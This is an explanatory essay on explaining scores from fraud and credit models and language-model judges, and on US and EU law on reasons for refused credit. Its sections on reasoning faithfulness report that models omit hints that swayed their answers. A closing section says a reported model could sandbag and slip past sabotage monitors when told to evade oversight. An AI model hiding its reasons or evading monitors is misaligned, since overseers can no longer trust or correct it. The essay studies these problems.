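Some developers would rather avoid the second calculation. Alexander, in *SHAP Is Not Production-Ready*, describes a fraud model in which symbolic rules run alongside a neural network and produce the explanation in the same pass as the score. A prediction with its explanation took 0.9 milliseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds for SHAP. The write-up appeared on Towards Data Science, and Developments Today's *Explainability that arrives with the prediction* reports further details from it. On one public dataset,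 the new model caught the same share of frauds as the baseline (a recall of 0.8469) but had a slightly lower AUC.

The test found the neuro-symbolic model 33 times faster than KernelSHAP, the slow version of SHAP that works with any model. That result doesn't apply to TreeSHAP, which most teams with a tree-based fraud model would use. TreeSHAP can't explain Alexander's neural network directly, so the test could not have used it instead. A more useful comparison for a fraud team is between two complete systems, the neuro-symbolic model and boosted trees with TreeSHAP. With trees as small as Feedzai's, TreeSHAP could well take less than 0.9 milliseconds.

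*CEI 2019 Fraud Explainability* (2019), a set of slides on fraud models from the French engineering school CentraleSupélec, reports that SHAP's explainer for neural networks was faster than KernelSHAP but gave different explanations. On a random forest, SHAP's explainer for trees was also faster, and its explanations were similar to KernelSHAP's. A team that switches to a faster method for a neural network therefore has to check whether the explanations change, as well as how much time it saves.

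The average of 30 milliseconds would still fit within a 200-millisecond limit, though the rare slow cases might not. Abolfadl's slow explainer took 19 times as long. A sampling method's running time depends on the model, the number of samples and the size of the background sample, so a time reported for "SHAP" is hard to interpret without those details.

Alexander's second complaint is stronger. Running KernelSHAP twice on the same payment gave two different explanations, which is awkward for a firm that may have to reproduce its reasons for a regulator. Fixing the random seed, as Jesus and colleagues did for LIME, makes the result repeatable but leaves the errors in it. More samples reduce the errors, but halving them takes about four times as many samples. The noise matters most when two inputs have nearly equal shares. If a lender reports the top four reasons and the fourth and fifth are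 almost tied, chance may decide which of them the customer sees.

Alexander's rules avoid this problem because they give the same output each time, but they may not give the right reasons. If the neural network also influences the score, the rules that fired explain only part of it, and their fidelity needs testing like that of any post-hoc method.

### What a missing input looks like

To use any method that divides up a score, a developer must choose what it means for an input to be missing, because most models cannot run with gaps in their data. Even an exact calculation is exact only for the meaning the developer chose.

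The simplest choice is to replace missing inputs with fixed values, such as zero or the average, but the value chosen can reverse the explanation for the same customer and model. For example, a customer's three-year-old account lowers the risk score when compared with an account of age zero, but raises it when compared with an average of five years.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point. One alternative is to draw missing values from past cases in general, and another is to draw them only from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range, such as approved applications. A lender with a points scorecard faces the same decision when it chooses either the average applicant or the applicants who only just passed as its reference point. The choice is visible in a scorecard, but in a SHAP program it may be a default setting that nobody at the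 bank has looked at.

The explanation also depends on the unit of the score. Jethani and colleagues allow for explaining the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of fraud) instead of the probability. In the example with the two addresses, the joint effect makes up 68% of the rise in probability but only about 19% of the rise in log-odds. The delivery address still gets the larger share, but someone looking for suspicious combinations would think the joint effect mattered less.

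### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs cause a harder version of the same problem. If a program fills in missing values from past cases without regard to the values it keeps, it can create impossible cases, such as an account opened last week with forty payments last year. The training data contains no cases like this, so the model's score for them may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the explanation.

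The program can avoid impossible cases by drawing missing values only from past cases that resemble the one in question, but it can then give an applicant a reason that the model never used. Suppose a credit model uses a customer's card utilisation and ignores total card debt, and that in the data the two always rise and fall together. An applicant scores 0.30 for risk when the average is 0.10. If the program fills in missing values without regard to the others, it attributes the whole 0.20 difference to utilisation. If it fills them in realistically, it attributes 0.10 to utilisation and 0.10 to debt, because anyone who knows the debt can work out the utilisation.

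Researchers call the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The distinction matters a lot in an audit for discrimination. If a model does not use race as an input but uses postcodes that are correlated with it, the first approach gives race a share of zero, and the second may give it a substantial one. The first result shows whether the model uses race directly. The second warns that the score carries information about race, which may be what the auditor wants to know. Reporting either result as the answer to both questions would be a mistake.

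Speed also affects how missing values are estimated. Realistic values are difficult to estimate when there are many inputs, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out two more elaborate approaches, one of which uses assumptions about cause and effect, because they considered both too slow for live payments. According to the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, TreeSHAP by default estimates the missing values from how the training cases divided at each branch, but it can also treat the inputs as independent. Two banks using different options could therefore both report exact TreeSHAP values that measure different things.

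Some critics reject Shapley values as explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that they provably lack rigour and can mislead decision-makers, and it recommends symbolic methods instead. An invented example illustrates the concern. A shop refuses every order over £1,000, accepts smaller orders if the address is known, and refuses the rest. Half of all orders are over the limit, and half in each group have a known address, so the shop refuses 75% of orders. It refuses an order over the limit whether or not the address is known. Yet when the address is known, the Shapley values for that refusal are 0.375 for the amount and −0.125 for the address, as if the known address had counted in the customer's favour.

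A known address does help in general, and its Shapley value correctly averages over situations in which it would have helped. But a customer who has just been refused is asking about this order. Shapley values are better suited to describing how a model treats an input across many situations than to identifying what would have changed one decision, which a counterfactual does directly.

### When explainers disagree

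Jesus and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP (in its TreeSHAP form) and TreeInterpreter on the same payments and the same deployed fraud model. Each explanation listed six inputs. Across all the payments, LIME's explanations used 34 of the 111 inputs, SHAP's used 89 and TreeInterpreter's used 107. The input LIME listed most often appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's most frequent input. The researchers also counted how many of the six inputs each pair of methods shared.

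| Pair of methods | Average overlap | Inputs in common, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |

Two random lists of six would overlap by about 5%, so the methods were all detecting something real. But a customer whose reasons came from LIME would see, on average, only one or two of the six reasons TreeInterpreter would have given. SHAP and TreeInterpreter probably agreed most because both follow the model's own branches, and TreeInterpreter amounts to SHAP with features added in a single order.

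The counts don't show which method was right. LIME's short list could mean that the model relies mostly on a few inputs, or that LIME's simple sum was too crude to detect the others. The disagreement would be less worrying if researchers could check both methods against a correct answer, but they have one only for models simple enough to read directly or for data they generated themselves.

Researchers usually test fidelity indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove the inputs in order of their supposed importance and see how quickly the model's confidence falls. In an insertion test, they put the inputs back in the same order and see how quickly its confidence recovers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran both tests on their eight versions of the Shapley value. Setting missing inputs to zero did best on deletion. Drawing them from cases with a chosen range of scores did best on insertion,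 but it also produced the explanations most sensitive to small changes in a case. These tests are partly circular, because removing an input again requires deciding what a missing input looks like, and a test may favour explanations based on the same decision.

Because explanation methods can disagree, a firm can choose one method and one set of background cases before it sees any results, record both with each decision, and run a second method on a sample of cases. If both methods rank the same input first, the main reason is fairly safe to report. If they don't, a person can change the disputed input and rerun the model to see how the score changes. An outside auditor needs to be able to run the same checks, because someone who controls a model can deliberately make its post-hoc explanations misleading.

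## Language models that write out reasons before they score

A language model can write out its reasons before it gives a verdict, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a post breaks a rule. The reasons are then part of the calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the score and cannot change it. The model can also give a number at once, which is much faster. Writing reasons first improves scoring on some tasks and worsens it on others, and the reasons may leave out whatever determined the score.

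### A number from one pass, or a written check first

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model runs once for each token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it, though it may need to run only once to give a score.

AI developers use reward models to score other language models' answers, either to train those models or to pick the best of several answers. A scalar reward model takes a question x and an answer y and outputs a single number, R(x, y) = r. It usually learns to do this from people's preferences between answers. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a scalar reward model reads the whole answer in one pass and writes no text, so it takes much less compute to run than the model that wrote the answer. Some reward models score each step of an answer instead,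 which shows roughly where a solution went wrong, but they can need many passes and are hard to train.

An ordinary language model can also produce a score in one pass. Before it writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A moderation team can ask the model whether a post is safe and use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. The team can then set its threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

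Neither method gives a reason. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write one before scoring. Their verifier receives a maths problem x and a proposed solution y, checks the solution step by step in writing, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes" at that point. Because a written check can itself contain mistakes, the verifier writes K different checks and averages the results:

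score(x, y) = (1/K) × [ p(Yes | x, y, v₁) + p(Yes | x, y, v₂) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K) ]

Here v₁ is the first written check, v₂ the second, and so on, and p(Yes | x, y, v₁) is the model's probability of "Yes" given the problem, the solution and the first check. The formula leaves out the fixed instructions in the prompt. If three checks gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be their average, 0.6. The researchers mostly used 32 checks.

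A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 4 seconds to write a 400-token check. That is 20 times the 200 milliseconds that Feedzai allows for a card payment. In 200 milliseconds, the model could write only 20 tokens, about one short sentence. With enough hardware, 32 checks can run side by side in close to 4 seconds, but the system still has to write 12,800 tokens for one score. A single machine writing the checks one after another would take more than two minutes.

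### Where written reasons make scores more accurate

One problem in the 2024 paper shows how the extra time can improve a score. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. The proposed solution treated $10 as the price of both services and so priced the pair at $8. A model that scored in one pass gave this solution 0.999. The verifier first wrote that the pair should cost $16, then gave the solution 0.0015.

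Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues measured the benefit by having a language model write many solutions to each problem and letting the scorer choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Results on four other sets of maths questions show how much of such a gain comes from the written checks.

| Maths questions | No scorer | One-pass scorer | Written checks |
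|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using any scorer. Written checks added 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, with larger gains on harder questions. In the college test, the system chose among 32 solutions and wrote 32 checks of each, or 1,024 checks per question.

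These verifiers learned from examples of written checks, and the quality of the examples mattered. Another language model wrote the examples, and it wrote better ones when it was given a correct solution to compare with. A judge without this training did worse than the trained verifiers, even when it was a more capable model and wrote just as many checks.

Since then, developers have built reward models that reason at greater length. One from 2025, RM-R1, writes out the criteria for a good answer and then applies them, according to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026). Many teams also use general-purpose language models as judges, with instructions but no special training. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that write out their reasoning were more accurate than judges that don't. With better prompts, the latter improved but were still less accurate.

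Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found less even gains from reasoning. They had three Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers, with and without reasoning. This comparison is cleaner than one between different models because little else changes. Accuracy improved mostly in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes made the model less accurate.

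Individual cases suggested that reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when the better answer was obvious on the surface, and did harm when the judge introduced irrelevant considerations and gave them weight. Larger models had less to gain because they judged better without reasoning. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the benefit for the strongest judges may be lower still. The researchers propose a router that turns reasoning on only for cases where it is likely to help.

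A scalar model trained for the job can also beat a much larger general judge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists average scores on three benchmarks that test whether a scorer prefers the better answer: 83.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, and 73.0 for GPT-4o as a judge. The comparison shows that a slower judge isn't necessarily better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the models also differ in training and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

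*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two approaches. One model writes a reasoning trace, and a scalar reward model reads it before giving a score. On a benchmark of answers with known correctness, the pair chose correctly 92.7% of the time in competition maths, 70.0% in graduate-level science and 61.6% in programming. It did markedly better on all three than either a plain scalar model or a model that writes its own verdict. Training rewards the first model for traces that help the scalar model match the known preferences, but a person may or may not be able to follow those traces.

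### Where written reasons make scores worse

A score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict because it also shows how close the case was. Writing out reasons first can remove some of that information from the score.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied language-model judges that rate answers from 1 to 9. A judge gives each rating a probability, and a program can take either the most likely rating or the average weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A wins. If the judge first writes an argument for each answer that ends in "so this deserves a 7", almost all the probability may move to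 7 for both, and A's lead in the average nearly disappears.

This narrowing appeared in every reported comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, was 0.103 without written reasons and 0.039 with them. The table shows how often the better answer in each pair received the higher average rating.

| Judge | With written reasons | Without |
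|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Dropping the reasons improved accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but by 1.4 points when the program used only the most likely rating. One would expect this smaller gain if writing reasons hurt accuracy mainly through the loss of spread. The fine differences contained useful information. Without written reasons, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and the average rating still identified the better answer in 72% of those ties.

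The result depends on whether the judges rate answers or choose between them. When choosing the better of two answers, the smaller judges did much worse without writing out their reasons first. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

This seems to contradict the 2024 results on maths, but the set-ups differ in two ways. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, mostly from general-purpose models, whereas the maths verifiers had been trained on examples of step-by-step checks. Wang's judges also wrote only one explanation each. Different explanations of the same case can lead to different verdicts, so averaging over 32 of them should restore some of the spread that a single explanation removes, though it requires 32 times as much writing.

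Reasoning before scoring can make a moderation model catch fewer unsafe texts when few false alarms are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that label text as safe or unsafe. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at the standard threshold of 0.5, a Llama-3-8B model trained for the task and using reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, far more than most services could accept. With the threshold raised until only 1% of safe texts were flagged, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. On a platform with 100,000 safe posts and 1,000 unsafe ones, either version would wrongly flag about 1,000 posts, but the faster version, without reasoning, would catch 400 of the unsafe posts and the slower one 138.

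The cause is again a loss of middling scores. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. No threshold can separate a mistake scored at 0.99 from correct decisions with similar scores. Confident mistakes would also fall outside a review band, so a human reviewer would not see them.

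Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't solve this. The stated figure is easier for a reviewer to understand, but it is a poor score. The reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit when the researchers turned reasoning off and read the probability directly. When it stated a confidence from 0 to 100 instead, it caught 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it.

Reasoning sometimes improves detection at strict thresholds. On a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the answers that the source text didn't support when it used reasoning, compared with 26.6% when it didn't. Averaging the scores from the two methods raised this to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues found that the average matched or beat the better of the two methods across their tests of unsupported answers, though a system that uses it has to wait for the slower method.

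### Planting a reason and looking for it

An auditor may read the trace to find out what produced a good score. Researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately written reasoning reflects the model's true reasons. They can't observe those reasons in full, so they plant a reason and check whether the trace mentions it.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. If the model's written reasons argue for C from the subject matter alone and don't mention the professor, they leave out what changed the answer.

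Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed the hint. The Anthropic team also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

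Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates are rough because they depend on what counts as a mention. Three automatic methods of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models are therefore meaningless, but this variation is too small to explain the gap of about 50 points between the lowest and highest rates.

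Most reasoning models write a long trace and then a short answer for the user, often with a brief explanation. A customer or reviewer may see only the short answer. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the trace and the answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
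|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case. Its traces often contained the hint, but none of its 819 visible answers did. A firm that logs only the final answer would lose most of the evidence.

The count could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses paraphrases, and it can match by accident because the keywords included "sequence" and "source", which are common in science questions. The model might also have given some of the wrong answers without any hint, in which case leaving out the hint was accurate.

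Tests with planted hints may not reflect real cases, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and writes a plausible argument each time, the arguments can't both be the real basis for its answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others on this test but still sometimes failed it.

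### Judges that give the verdict first

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the hint test to judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six language models pairs of answers to compare and attached false labels, for example that one answer was from 1950 and the other from 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. In a creative-writing test, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its reasons. Qwen3-235B mentioned them 57% of the time on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with fewer kinds of label, also found that judges' reasons often omit such shortcuts.

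In the 2026 study, the judges were told to give their chosen answer and then a short reason. A language model writes in order, so if the judges followed that format, the reason could not have affected the verdict and was a post-hoc explanation from the same model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about reasons that follow a verdict, but weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

If a model writes its verdict before its reasons, a system can act on the verdict within a fraction of a second, and the reasons can arrive 4 seconds later. However, reasons written after the verdict have no influence on it.

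*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examines a stricter order, in which the judge must commit to its evidence before it scores and ranks the texts. A reviewer can then at least compare the evidence with the texts, but a misleading label could still influence which evidence the judge picks.

### Whether the answer needed the reasoning

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they affect the score. The score may already be determined before the model starts to write, in which case the written reasons are closer to a justification of the score than to the calculation that produced it.

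In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when the model's answer becomes fixed. They used three methods at many points along each trace. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict the model's final answer from its activations (the numbers it computes internally). They also cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, and they had a separate language model read the trace so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

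On MMLU, a test that relies largely on recalled knowledge, the first two methods could predict the final answer with high accuracy from near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that the model was working out the harder answers in writing. For GPT-OSS-120B, the contrast between the two tests was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227.

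Stopping the model early when the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. With those cuts, a 400-token trace would take 0.8 or 2.8 seconds instead of 4. But on easy cases, stopping early can leave out most of the text that a reviewer would have read and might have taken for the explanation, even though removing it doesn't change the answer.

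The finding may not hold for every model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that did not reproduce the early answers. Just before the text first mentioned an option that the model would later reject, the probe identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer only 30.3% of the time (guessing would give about 25%). A probe may therefore sometimes detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. The paper presents this only as supporting evidence and does not claim to contradict the earlier result. Boppana and colleagues had already found that the final answer was harder to read early in smaller models.

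In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models that must decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. They found that a simple probe could often predict the decision before the model had written anything. They then altered the model's activations to push the decision the other way, which flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. After a flip, the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision with reasons unrelated to the researchers' intervention, which had caused the change.

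Developers without access to a model's activations can still test whether a verdict depends on the model's written reasoning. They can cut the reasoning short or insert an error, then see whether the verdict changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, and according to Young, the dependence varied widely between tasks, so a moderation team would need to run the test on its own kind of case.

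A trace that passes may still be incomplete. When a verifier writes out the arithmetic that exposes a pricing error, it probably needed that arithmetic to catch the error, but a misleading label on the solution could also have affected the score without appearing in the text.

### Traces that are becoming harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, and reported that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for oversight. The company measures monitorability, or how well a reader of the reasoning trace can detect what the model is doing. Monitorability is a looser standard than fidelity, because a trace can omit many of the model's reasons and still reveal the one a monitor is looking for. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial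 decrease" from previous models.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

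These tests concern models that hide misbehaviour, and they don't measure how well Astra would explain a grade or a moderation decision. They do give reason to doubt that written reasons will become more revealing as models improve. Some researchers argue that traces are still valuable because they can expose a problem without fully describing the model's reasoning. That argument supports using a trace to find faults, since a mention of a leaked answer key is worth investigating whatever else the text omits. It gives much less support for clearing a decision because the trace contains nothing suspicious. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes.

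## The case for keeping both a score and a reason

The argument for keeping both a score and a reason is that people use them for different purposes. A lender uses scores to manage thousands of loans at once, while an applicant or an auditor uses a reason to check whether the lender got one of them wrong. Reasons are useful for this even though a written reason can leave out what decided a case, and a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model.

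### What a lender can do with a score

Suppose a lender earns £300 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £2,700 on each default. If the probability of default is p, its expected profit on a loan is

300 × (1 − p) − 2,700 × p

This is zero when p is 0.1, so the lender sets its threshold at 10%. If 8,000 applicants score below 10% and the lender has money for only 6,000 loans, it can lend to the 6,000 with the lowest scores. If its profit on a good loan later falls to £200, the break-even point drops to about 6.9%, and the lender can move the threshold the same day without changing the model. A list of reasons would not let it set a threshold, rank applicants or adjust to a change in profit.

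The calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual default rates. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans that score about 8%. It makes £60,000 if 80 borrowers default, but loses £90,000 if 130 do. The lender could lose that money even if every explanation of those scores were faithful to the model, because the explanations show only how the model arrived at 8%. Checking whether 8% was right requires comparing the scores with how many borrowers defaulted.

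Banks routinely run checks like this. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed a project manager whose bank measures its models' errors every quarter. He said the checks can expose problems such as a "dip in the input data".

### What an applicant can do with a reason

The same lender refuses an applicant who scores 14%. That number may be accurate for people with records like hers, but she can do very little with it. If the lender tells her the main reason was two missed payments on a store card, she can look for them in her credit file. If she never had the card, the file probably contains somebody else's account. With the mistake corrected, she might score 6% and get the loan.

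The lender's own tests would probably never find this error. One mixed-up file among thousands has almost no effect on calibration, and the lender cannot learn whether she would have repaid a loan that it didn't make. NASCUS, the association of state credit-union supervisors in the United States, says the notices that lenders send are meant to help consumers improve their credit or "rectify mistakes made by creditors".

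Reasons are also useful when counted across many decisions. If "length of residence" is the main reason for 5% of refusals in March and 40% in April, so many applicants are unlikely to have just moved house. An auditor would check whether someone had changed the application form or the database. A sudden rise in the average score would also be a warning, but it wouldn't point to the address field.

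### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Regulation B already makes American lenders give specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, explains how this applies to scoring systems. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason, the lender must list it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

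The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American notice can therefore be little more than a list of input names. Such a list would be enough to prompt the applicant in the example to check her credit file, but it wouldn't show her how much the missed payments had lowered her score.

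Lenders have some freedom in choosing the reasons. Under the commentary, they can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed, or use any method with substantially similar results. The first two methods ranked the reasons differently on the invented scorecard discussed earlier, so with 50 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of method could change which reasons the applicant sees.

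Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the source of the reasons then depends on where the application failed.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score led to a refusal | The factors in the score |
| The application passed the score, but a person refused it | The factors that the person reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The score fell in the review band, and a person refused the application | Both the score and the person's review |
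| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal | That fact |

A lender with a review band therefore has to keep the reasons behind the score as well as the reviewer's own. It also can't substitute the explanation that comes with a credit bureau's score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal, usually with up to four factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the decision. The lender may have refused the loan because of something the bureau never scored, such as the applicant's income.

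The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms and, according to NASCUS, held that the duty to give reasons applies equally to "black box" models. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders lost an explicit statement about algorithms, but the regulation was not repealed, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons.

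The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the duty to give reasons unchanged, according to its summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The largest change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. In May, the bureau also dropped reasons for refusal from the data that small-business lenders must report to it. Applicants still receive their reasons, but researchers and regulators will have fewer to study in aggregate.

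The April changes took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Both cases concern protections against discrimination that the bureau removed or narrowed.

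### European rulings on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has explained in two rulings how these rules apply to credit scores.

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. According to the judgment, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which elements it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the decisions.

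If SCHUFA was right that the lender made the decision, OQ couldn't get an explanation from either company. The agency would not owe her one, and the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case pointed out this gap, and the CJEU closed it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Calculating the score therefore counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Agencies may still dispute how strongly a particular lender relies on the score.

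The second ruling concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good, so the score alone could not explain the refusal. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient as an explanation.

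An expert appointed later in the case thought CK should get much more: the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU set a different test, described in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor easy to understand. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information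 to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This goes further than the American commentary. "Length of residence" can be a sufficient reason in the United States, but a European customer couldn't learn from it how the company used that information. However, a plain description of the procedure is harder to verify than the expert's formula and list of scores, so a regulator may need those to check that the description is true.

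Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 covers only such systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

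### Weeks to explain a score that took milliseconds

An American lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can include its reasons in that notice, or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them and supply them within 30 days of the request. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request for information, and two more if the request is complex.

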